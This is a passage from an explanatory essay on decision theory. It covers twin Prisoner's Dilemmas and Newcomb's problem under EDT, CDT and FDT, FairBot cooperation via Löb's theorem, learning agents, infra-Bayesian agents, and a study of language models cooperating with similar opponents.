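Suppose two exact twins both deliberate in Huttegger's way. Each leans towards cooperating, then learns enough about herself to stop treating her choice as evidence, and defects. They get $1,000 each. Their choices were perfectly correlated throughout, and each twin lost only her uncertainty about how her deliberation would end. The agent who computes Drescher's forecast and then takes the better option loses money in the same way. If the twins could choose beforehand how to deliberate, they would choose a way that ends in cooperation. The reconciliation therefore gives up the cooperation that made EDT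 attractive to copies.

It also doesn't extend to every case in which the theories differ. Khan applies the model to Death in Damascus, in which Death has predicted which city Tereza will be in tomorrow and will wait for her there. Surviving adds 10 to her utility, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo subtracts 1. An EDT agent stays, because Death will probably find her in either city and staying avoids the loss of 1. A CDT agent can't settle, because whichever city she leans towards, the other looks safer. If she can use a random device, some versions of CDT have her flee with a probability slightly below one half. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, the outcome here depends on the details of how the agent's self-knowledge grows. Khan finds that EDT agrees with CDT only under further, questionable assumptions.

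### Private knowledge

*When to take one box, when to take two* requires that in any real Newcomb problem, nothing the agent knows privately, including how her deliberation is going, should change how reliable she thinks the prediction about her is. This condition fails for people who know which category the predictor has put them in, and can also fail for someone who decides by dice. Suppose the predictor can foresee her odds but not her roll. Once she has decided to one-box with probability 80%, she can infer that box B is full however the dice land, so her final choice is no longer evidence of what the box contains.

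Other private knowledge reduces a − b less. The paper considers a predictor that sorts people into groups, is right 70% of the time, and overlooks a trait of the agent's that only one person in five shares. Under one set of assumptions about how such groups differ, the agent should believe the forecast is right with probability 56%. That still makes a − b about 0.12, more than a hundred times the 0.001 that EDT requires. People know a great deal about themselves that a predictor doesn't, but this knowledge would have to be remarkably informative to bring a − b below that threshold.

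Huttegger arrives at two-boxing by arguing that the correlation disappears, and the 2026 paper by arguing that it can remain but is no reason to one-box. The paper makes an exception for a predictor that simulates the agent's thoughts in full, since an agent who may be the simulation should one-box even under CDT. The paper also recommends defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The exception doesn't apply to twins in separate rooms, because neither twin's choice causes the other's.

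There is some evidence that people's cooperation depends on not knowing what the other player did. The paper cites experiments by the psychologists Shafir and Tversky in which people sometimes cooperated when they were uncertain of the other player's choice, but would have defected if they had learned it, whether she had cooperated or defected.

### Copies that are only similar

FDT seems safe from the tickle defence, because an FDT agent doesn't treat her act as evidence. She supposes that the function she shares with her twin returns "cooperate", whatever she has learned about herself. But this requires them to share a function, and *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022) argues that real agents hardly ever would. They can only approximate an ideal decision theory, for example by sampling a few outcomes or using rules of thumb for hard planning problems. Two agents will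 do this differently, so they compute different functions.

In the corresponding graph, arrows lead from the ideal theory to each agent's approximation, and from there to the agent's act. An agent who intervenes on the output of her own approximation cuts the arrow into it. Her intervention changes neither the ideal theory nor the other agent's approximation, so defecting looks $1,000 better. But the approximations are still correlated, because both derive from the same theory. An agent who conditions on her choice instead of intervening takes this correlation into account and can cooperate.

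Suppose each agent follows the ideal recommendation 90% of the time, with independent errors, and considers it equally likely that the theory recommends cooperating or defecting. If one agent cooperates, the other cooperates with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. If the first defects, the other cooperates with probability 18%. The gap between these probabilities is 0.64, and a gap of 0.001 would be enough. Even agents who followed the theory only 52% of the time would be similar enough, with a gap of (2 × 0.52 − 1)² = 0.0016.

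However, this assumes that the agent doesn't yet know what the ideal theory recommends. If she becomes 99.9% sure that it recommends cooperating, the gap falls to about 0.007, and at 99.99% it falls to about 0.0007, which is too small to justify cooperating. The recommendation then works like a tickle, because the only remaining variation comes from each agent's own errors, which are independent. The post favours a form of UDT in which the agent conditions on her choice from an earlier state of belief. That would preserve the correlation, but somebody has to decide which earlier state to use, as in policy selection.

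FDT might still lead the two agents to cooperate if they happened to approximate the theory in the same way. According to the post, there are countless ways to approximate it, and the slightest difference breaks the link between the agents' choices. This objection isn't decisive for the twins' payoffs, because an FDT agent should cooperate if there is more than 1 chance in 1,000 that the other computes the same function. The objection is much stronger for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, where the chance would have to be above one half.

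Perhaps both agents follow the ideal theory exactly on easy problems and approximate it only on hard ones. The post replies that they would then have to agree on exactly which problems are easy, because it treats all of an agent's recommendations for those problems as one function. This seems too strict, because agents that differ on hard problems can still share the short calculation that settles an easy one, just as two calculators that disagree about square roots can both compute 6288 + 1048.

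Agents might also converge on an obvious standard way to approximate the theory, if there is one. But an agent with more computing power would have to give up some accuracy to match a weaker one. Convergence would also strengthen the correlation between them, so it gives no reason to prefer intervening to conditioning. Each agent could instead imagine that she is carrying out the ideal theory and that the other's approximation depends on her. But if each knows that the other reasons this way, each expects the other to cooperate and sees a chance to defect unnoticed, so both defect.

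Conditioning doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If two developers start their AIs from slightly different principles and let them develop from there, the AIs' later choices may be only weakly correlated. An agent with little computing power may also overlook a correlation that exists.

A commenter on the post questions whether the graph should be taken this seriously. People add logical facts to a causal model to predict what follows from their decisions, and different agents may find different models useful. An agent therefore need not treat two nearly identical approximations as unconnected. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to mean something similar when they write that an imperfect model of the agent weakens the dependence without eliminating it. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how much weaker the dependence becomes. And if an FDT agent assumes that the other's choice follows hers to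 the degree that they are similar, it is no longer clear how she differs from an agent who conditions.

Newcomb's problem is easier for FDT in this respect. The predictor tries to model this particular agent, including her mistakes, so the forecast can depend on her approximation even if no other agent uses it.

### Twins in unequal roles

Even exact copies may fail to cooperate if they are in different positions. In *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a deterministic agent plays against its clone. One randomly becomes the guard and the other the inmate, and each learns its role before choosing. Payoffs are listed with the inmate's first.

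| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the agent intervenes on what its decision function returns for the observation it has made. The guard sets the output for "guard", but the inmate's act depends on the output for "inmate". Neither output determines the other, because a function can return different outputs for different inputs. So each twin treats the other's act as fixed and defects, and they get −1 and 0 instead of 3 and 4.

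An agent that chose a policy before learning its role could expect 3.5 from cooperating in both roles, 0.5 from cooperating in only one, and −0.5 from always defecting. It would not want to become an agent that follows this formula, so the formula isn't reflectively consistent.

Dai found the same fault in UDT 1.0, and choosing a whole policy fixes it here too. When a reader pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses whole policies, the post's author conceded that the objection applies only to the simpler version. The fix also doesn't require the agent to gamble on a role it doesn't have. A guard that already knows its role gets 4 if both twins follow the cooperative policy and 0 if both defect, so this is one of Demski's all-upside cases.

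### Cooperation by proof

In all these cases, the more an agent knows about the other's choice, the less reason it seems to have to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that cooperate because of such knowledge. The programs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's code. The simplest solution is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with a program whose code is identical to its own. It therefore defects against a program that behaves identically but has different code.

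FairBot instead cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that the other program cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

When two FairBots meet, each looks for a proof that the other cooperates. Slepnev proved that they cooperate, though one might expect both to find no proof and defect.

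1. If there is a proof that F cooperates, G finds it and cooperates. If there is a proof that G cooperates, F finds it and cooperates.
2. Suppose there is a proof that both cooperate. Then there is a proof for each of them separately, so both do cooperate.
3. Arithmetic can follow this reasoning, so it proves that if "both cooperate" is provable, then both cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves that both cooperate. F and G find the proofs they need and cooperate.

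Löb's theorem also made an agent take $5 instead of $10 and kept another from crossing a safe bridge, but here it leads to the best outcome for both programs. The proof doesn't assume that F and G are the same program. They can be written in different programming languages and can even look for proofs in different formal systems, provided that the systems have enough in common. FairBots avoid the problem of approximate copies because each responds to what it can prove about the other, so they don't need to compute the same function.

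Like the agent that computes Drescher's forecast, FairBot determines what the other program does before it acts. It would gain by defecting at that point, but its rule is to cooperate once it has proved that the other program cooperates. If it defected instead, the other FairBot could never have proved that it cooperates.

A CDT agent can accept this reasoning when it chooses which program to send into the game, because the other program will read the code and respond to it. The pair of programs is called a program equilibrium if neither sender could do better by sending a different one.

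FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, when FairBot could safely defect. PrudentBot corrects this by cooperating only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. It still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

### Programs with limited time

No real program can search through every proof, so Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, limit the search to proofs of at most k characters. Their version of FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof within that limit that the other program cooperates. If k is large enough, two of these programs still cooperate with each other. The researchers asked roughly 100 computer science students and academics what the programs would do, and around 95% guessed that they would run out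 of proofs to check and defect.

They also describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other defects. Two such programs defect against each other, even though the rule sounds friendlier. This again follows from a version of Löb's theorem, because a short proof that both defect would make both defect.

Two programs can cooperate even if neither is certain that the other will. Suppose each looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. Then both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% if q is 95%. Another version only has to prove that *if* it cooperates, the other does too, which is closer to how an FDT agent thinks about its twin. This version cooperates with copies of itself and with the bounded FairBot.

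A proof search that tries every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But the theorem holds for any search order, so two programs that tried the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjectured that an ordinary computer could run such a game with practical search methods, but left open how much the two programs could then differ.

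A bounded FairBot cooperates only with programs it can verify will cooperate. It won't cooperate with a program whose code is too tangled to analyse, even if that program would cooperate. Similarly, an agent gains nothing by one-boxing if it decides to do so through a calculation too long for its predictor to follow. Bounded agents can therefore keep cooperating after further thought if they decide to cooperate through reasoning short enough for others to check and don't let later calculations overturn that decision.

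### How language models respond to similarity

AI agents that meet may not be able to read each other's code, but they often run on the same or similar models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models cooperate more when told that the other player is similar to them. Nine models played a single Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt gave a similarity score from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten, but at this stage the score wasn't based on any measurement. The researchers sampled each decision ten times.

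| Model | What happens as the score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | no cooperation at 0%, full cooperation from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then drops to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | always defects |
| GPT-4o | mixes both actions at every score, cooperating slightly more as the score rises |

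When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

The written reasoning of the models that cooperated suggests that they were mostly not being generous, since they cited their own payoff as an important consideration throughout. As the score rose, they argued more often that similar agents would choose alike, in up to 96% of cases. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as a CDT agent would, and defected even at a score of 100%.

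Kundu and colleagues also propose a formal model of this reasoning. An agent considering a change of strategy assumes that the other player will make the same change with probability b and otherwise won't change. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium if b is above one half. EDT gives the same threshold for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so most of the models that switched to cooperating were slightly more cautious than EDT requires. Giving models more time to reason brought their behaviour closer to the formal model, so more thought didn't generally undo cooperation, at least in this experiment.

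It is much less clear that the models were responding to a real correlation. In a further test, five models were told in some prompts that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised such scores as meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. Some models also cooperated less when the prompt described the same measure in terms of differences instead of similarities.

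The researchers then measured how similar five of the models really were by comparing their answers on four sets of test questions, and told the models these similarity scores before they played. Each model received 1 if both defected and 2 if both cooperated. With scores based on moral dilemmas, the average payoff was 1.73. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the models' answers differed so much that they nearly always defected, and the average was 1.02. When the models instead read each other's answers and reasoning on that exam and judged the similarity themselves, they gave much higher scores and the average rose to 1.62. They did better here because they overestimated how alike they were, but a less trusting opponent could exploit that error.

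The experiment used mostly inexpensive models and simple games, and cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players. More fundamentally, an EDT agent needs to know how much more likely the other player is to cooperate in this game if the agent cooperates. A similarity score, such as 95% agreement on moral dilemmas, doesn't measure that. Past games may not reveal it either. If both models have defected every time, they have agreed perfectly, but no game shows what one does when the other cooperates.

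## What do agents that learn from repeated decisions end up doing?

A learning agent can find out how another player responds to cooperation by sometimes cooperating and recording what it earns. If it judges every way of choosing by the results, it may not need a theory of logical counterfactuals or an ideal prior over logical facts. Several theories take this approach. Whether their agents one-box depends largely on whether the predictor foresees each choice or only the agent's general behaviour.

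### Testing promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it chooses an option, estimates the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. The theory doesn't specify what rewards the other options would have given, so the agent never has to work them out.

A boundedly rational inductive agent considers a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent tests the hypothesis by taking that option and comparing the actual reward with the promised one.

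- It doesn't overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- It has grounds for rejecting hypotheses. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it infinitely often. In the rounds where the agent rejects it, the running total of rewards minus promises from those tests must fall without limit.

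An agent could meet the first condition alone while making any choices, provided it kept its estimates low. The second condition raises those estimates to whatever a reliable hypothesis promises, so the agent has to earn that much.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its total wealth. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much therefore run out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so it gets further chances, but the total handed out per round shrinks towards zero. The auction resembles a logical inductor's market, except that the bets are on rewards instead of mathematical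 statements.

### Digits of pi

Suppose that in round t the agent can take a sure payoff x, which varies from round to round, or a bet that pays the 2^t-th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payoff and promises x. It is never wrong, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, it earns 0.5 on average when it tests this hypothesis, so it has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis. The same is true for any promise below one half. The agent must therefore earn the larger of x and one half on average, so in nearly every round it must bet if x is below one half and take the sure payoff if x is above it.

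The agent thus learns to treat a distant digit as a fair coin without having this built into its prior. But it may first bet badly on any finite number of digits. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could, in practice, determine the odds at which an agent should bet on a single open conjecture. So their criterion doesn't constrain what an agent does in a one-off logical mugging.

If a hypothesis can calculate the digit in time, it can recommend the bet exactly when the digit is 1 and deliver the reward it promises, so the agent learns to use the digit. In a series of logical muggings, the agent should then learn to refuse to pay. A hypothesis that recommends refusing promises no loss, and that promise is always accurate. The theory requires only the best reward in the current round, and the $10,000 arrives in other rounds, where the agent has nothing to decide. An agent using Demski's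 earlier method, which compares whole strategies by their average over a sequence, does pay.

### Newcomb's problem in every round

Suppose a predictor foresees every choice correctly. The agent gets $1,000,000 whenever it one-boxes, so a hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and predicts this payoff is always right. The agent must then earn $1,000,000 on average, which requires one-boxing in nearly every round. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that their agents learn to one-box and generally choose as EDT recommends.

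The same reasoning leads to two-boxing if a hypothesis can compute the forecast first and the forecast stays the same whatever the agent then does. The hypothesis recommends taking both boxes, and promises $1,001,000 if the forecast is one-boxing and $1,000 if it is two-boxing. These promises are also always accurate, so the agent has to earn what two-boxing pays given each forecast, and it takes both boxes in nearly every round. An accurate predictor then nearly always leaves box B empty, so even with unlimited practice the agent usually gets only $1,000, as in Agent Simulates Predictor.

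Such a forecast can't be right every time. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no hypothesis within the time limit can compute all of the agent's choices. If one hypothesis could, another could always recommend the option the agent won't choose and promise the maximum reward, and the agent would never test it. But a forecast that fails only during rare tests is enough for the agent to learn to two-box.

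### Learning what each action pays

Most practical learning agents are simpler. A value-based reinforcement learner keeps an estimate of the reward from each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what such learners do when rewards depend on their policy as well as their actions.

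In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor forecasts one-boxing with the same probability. The opaque box holds 10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box always holds 5. One-boxing therefore yields an average reward of 10p, and two-boxing yields 10p + 5. Weighting these by how often the agent makes each choice gives an overall average of 5 + 5p.

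| Probability of one-boxing | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Agent's overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing gives the agent 5 more reward than one-boxing, whatever its current habits. The agent therefore learns to two-box more and more often, and its average reward falls to 5 from as much as 10.

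Bell and colleagues prove that a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy if its estimates become accurate and it increasingly takes the action it rates highest. A policy is ratifiable if, given that the agent follows it, every action the agent takes has the highest expected reward. If some other action were better under the policy, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect this and it would move away from the policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable, so the learner can't converge to the policy that earns most.

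The learner can settle on one-boxing if it stops trying two-boxing. The proof then requires only that the actions it still takes yield equal rewards, which is trivially true if there is only one. But such a learner one-boxes because it has never found out what reward two-boxing yields.

This result is compatible with Oesterheld and colleagues' agents one-boxing, because the predictors differ. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor forecasts the action itself with fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary learning problem. With 99% accuracy and the usual amounts, the agent learns to one-box because doing so earns far more. They consider their version more realistic for AI, since a program can act at random while someone who reads its code still knows the probabilities.

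One example is a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving looks better. Once the car always drives carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut it off. The random trials measured the effect of driving carefully on a single day, not the effect of being known as a careful driver.

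A learner could instead estimate the value of whole policies. It would find that the value, 5 + 5p, is highest when p is 1, so it would one-box. This seems to be the right fix for Newcomb's problem, but the learner must try each policy for long enough that others come to expect it.

Some value-based learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, if escaping Death is worth 10, dying is worth 0 and there is no penalty for fleeing, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always strongly favours one action can't converge to this policy. In simulations of a variant, learners that shifted gradually towards the better action did converge if they became decisive slowly enough.

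### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, evaluates whole policies from the start. It is meant for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the whole world, because the world contains the agent itself and others at least as complex. Such an agent doesn't assign probabilities to some of its uncertainty, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, and it judges a policy by the worst case it considers possible.

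Formally, the agent has a set of evaluators, and each assigns a policy the value

λ × E_μ(f) + b,

where f is the reward for a complete history of actions and observations, μ gives the probabilities of these histories, λ is a weight, and b is a fixed amount. The policy's value is the lowest that any evaluator in the set assigns. The set can vary with the policy, which is how the agent represents a predictor.

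When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds their expected reward to b instead of discarding it. If a fair coin would have given a reward of 10 on heads, then after tails the agent gives the remaining histories half weight, adds 5 to b, and rescales the result. This is meant to keep later evaluations consistent with the original plan, much as UDT still counts worlds that conflict with what it has observed.

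Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version. In their Newcomb test, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The policy is then worth

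11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p.

The average payoff rises with p if the accuracy α is above 0.55, so one-boxing is the best policy above that threshold and two-boxing is the best policy below it. At 90% accuracy, always one-boxing earns $9 on average and always two-boxing earns $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy.

However, the researchers gave the agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty to guard against. It one-boxed because it compared policies, as a UDT agent would. An EDT agent one-boxes here too, although Aryal and colleagues say it does so for the wrong reason.

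In another experiment, the agent did have to learn. It faces two slot machines without knowing which one pays $1 with probability 70% and which with probability 30%. In a risky world, the better machine also occasionally costs the player $1,000. An ordinary Bayesian agent needs a prior probability of being in a risky world, but the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one. Regret here is how much less an agent can expect to earn than somebody who knows which world they are in.

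| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Worst-case reasoning protected the agent against a very bad prior, but it did no better than a good prior, and did much worse when the world was mostly safe. None of this helps with a digit of pi, because the evaluators in this version cover histories of actions and observations. If the agent calculates a digit between two observations, the calculation rules out no history whose value the agent could keep.

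### Can learners cooperate?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Oesterheld and colleagues' agents can learn to cooperate even though each cares only about the current round. Their folk theorem uses the highest payoff that a player can guarantee itself with a single action, whatever the other does. With the twins' payoffs, a player can guarantee itself $1,000 by defecting. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their guaranteed amounts, there are two boundedly rational inductive agents whose play comes as close to that pattern as one likes. Conversely, any such agent earns at least its guaranteed amount in the long run.

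Cooperation can last if defecting earns little whenever an agent tests it. Suppose both agents cooperate in most rounds and each estimates its reward at $900,000. A hypothesis that recommends defecting promises $1,001,000, so the agent must keep testing it. In the proof, the agents' random choices are coordinated so that whenever one tests an action, the other defects. Defecting then earns only $1,000, which gives the agent grounds to reject the hypothesis. Learners that minimise regret, by contrast, necessarily end up defecting.

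The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, not that it is likely. It also covers pairs that defect in almost every round and cooperate just often enough to average slightly more than $1,000. If the other agent kept cooperating during tests, defecting would earn the promised $1,001,000 and cooperation would break down, as it did for Garrabrant's exploring agent. These learners need a long history and well-matched tests to cooperate, whereas two FairBots can cooperate in a single game.

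Oesterheld and colleagues also have a good reason not to require agents to minimise regret, which can mean earning as little as possible. Regret here is how much less an agent earns than its best option would have paid. Suppose that when an agent one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing pays 1/4 + p/2 and two-boxing pays p/4 more. An agent that always one-boxes earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4. An agent that always two-boxes earns 1/4, the least possible, but has no regret, because the predictor expected two-boxing and so one-boxing would have paid no more.

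### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes another reason for agents to cooperate. An ordinary Bayesian learner has hypotheses about its surroundings and updates them on what it perceives. The paper's agent has hypotheses about the whole universe, including itself, so it also updates on its own actions. If it thinks another agent may run the same program, its own choice is evidence of what the other will do.

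The paper works this out for two identical agents that don't know they are identical. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and care only about the current round. Each initially gives probability c to the other being a copy, and otherwise regards the other's program as an independent draw from the same prior. Let m_k be the probability that a program from this prior defects in each of the first k rounds against an opponent that does the same. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

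c / (c + (1 − c) × m_k).

With these payoffs, cooperating is better once the probability that the other agent is a copy is above one half. Suppose c is 30%, m_1 is one half and m_2 is one quarter. The probability is then 46% after one round and 63% after two, so both agents defect twice and cooperate from the third round on. They start cooperating without having seen each other cooperate, because their matching defections are evidence that they are copies, and copies would also match in cooperating.

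If c is too low, the agents defect forever. For example, if 10% of the programs in the prior always defect against a defector, m_k never falls below 0.1, and the agents start cooperating only if c is above about 9%. The paper argues that simplicity favors a high c, because describing two copies takes about half as much information as describing two different agents of similar complexity.

The corresponding solution for a game is an embedded equilibrium. It requires a shared probability distribution q over the universes that the known relations between the agents allow, and the actual universe must be one of these. Each agent's policy must then be a best response when the agent judges actions it might actually take by their true consequences, and actions it never takes by what q implies given that action.

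In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose q gives probability 1 − ε to both cooperating and ε to both defecting, where ε is tiny. If both twins cooperate, each gets 2. Under q, if one twin defects, the other does too, so a twin considering defection expects 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an embedded equilibrium, and with this q mutual defection is not. Making ε smaller doesn't weaken the link between the twins' choices, so a twin can be almost certain that she will cooperate and still have a reason to do so. Huttegger's deliberator, by contrast, loses that reason as she learns about herself.

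But the result depends on q. If the other agent's policy is fixed under q, the definition gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which both defect. In the paper, q comes from nature or a designer, for example through kinship or through a developer training an agent against itself. In a single game, the agents have no earlier rounds from which to learn whether q is right.

Learning doesn't always correct such beliefs either. In repeated games where agents know the payoffs and see each other's actions, agents with the same beliefs approach an embedded equilibrium if those beliefs gave the actual universe some probability from the start. If the agents must also learn the payoffs, almost any behaviour can persist. For example, an agent may wrongly believe that departing from its policy would be catastrophic, so it never tries and never discovers its mistake.

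The theory also barely covers facts an agent learns by thinking. It idealises the agent as a perfect predictor, which would need an oracle that no ordinary computer can provide. More reasoning gives such an agent no new information, though it can help an imperfect predictor approximate the ideal. The convergence proofs cover agents that use their predictions to plan a number of steps ahead, but not yet agents that improve their choices by reasoning step by step before they act, as language models do. An agent of this second kind might work out a forecast halfway through its reasoning.
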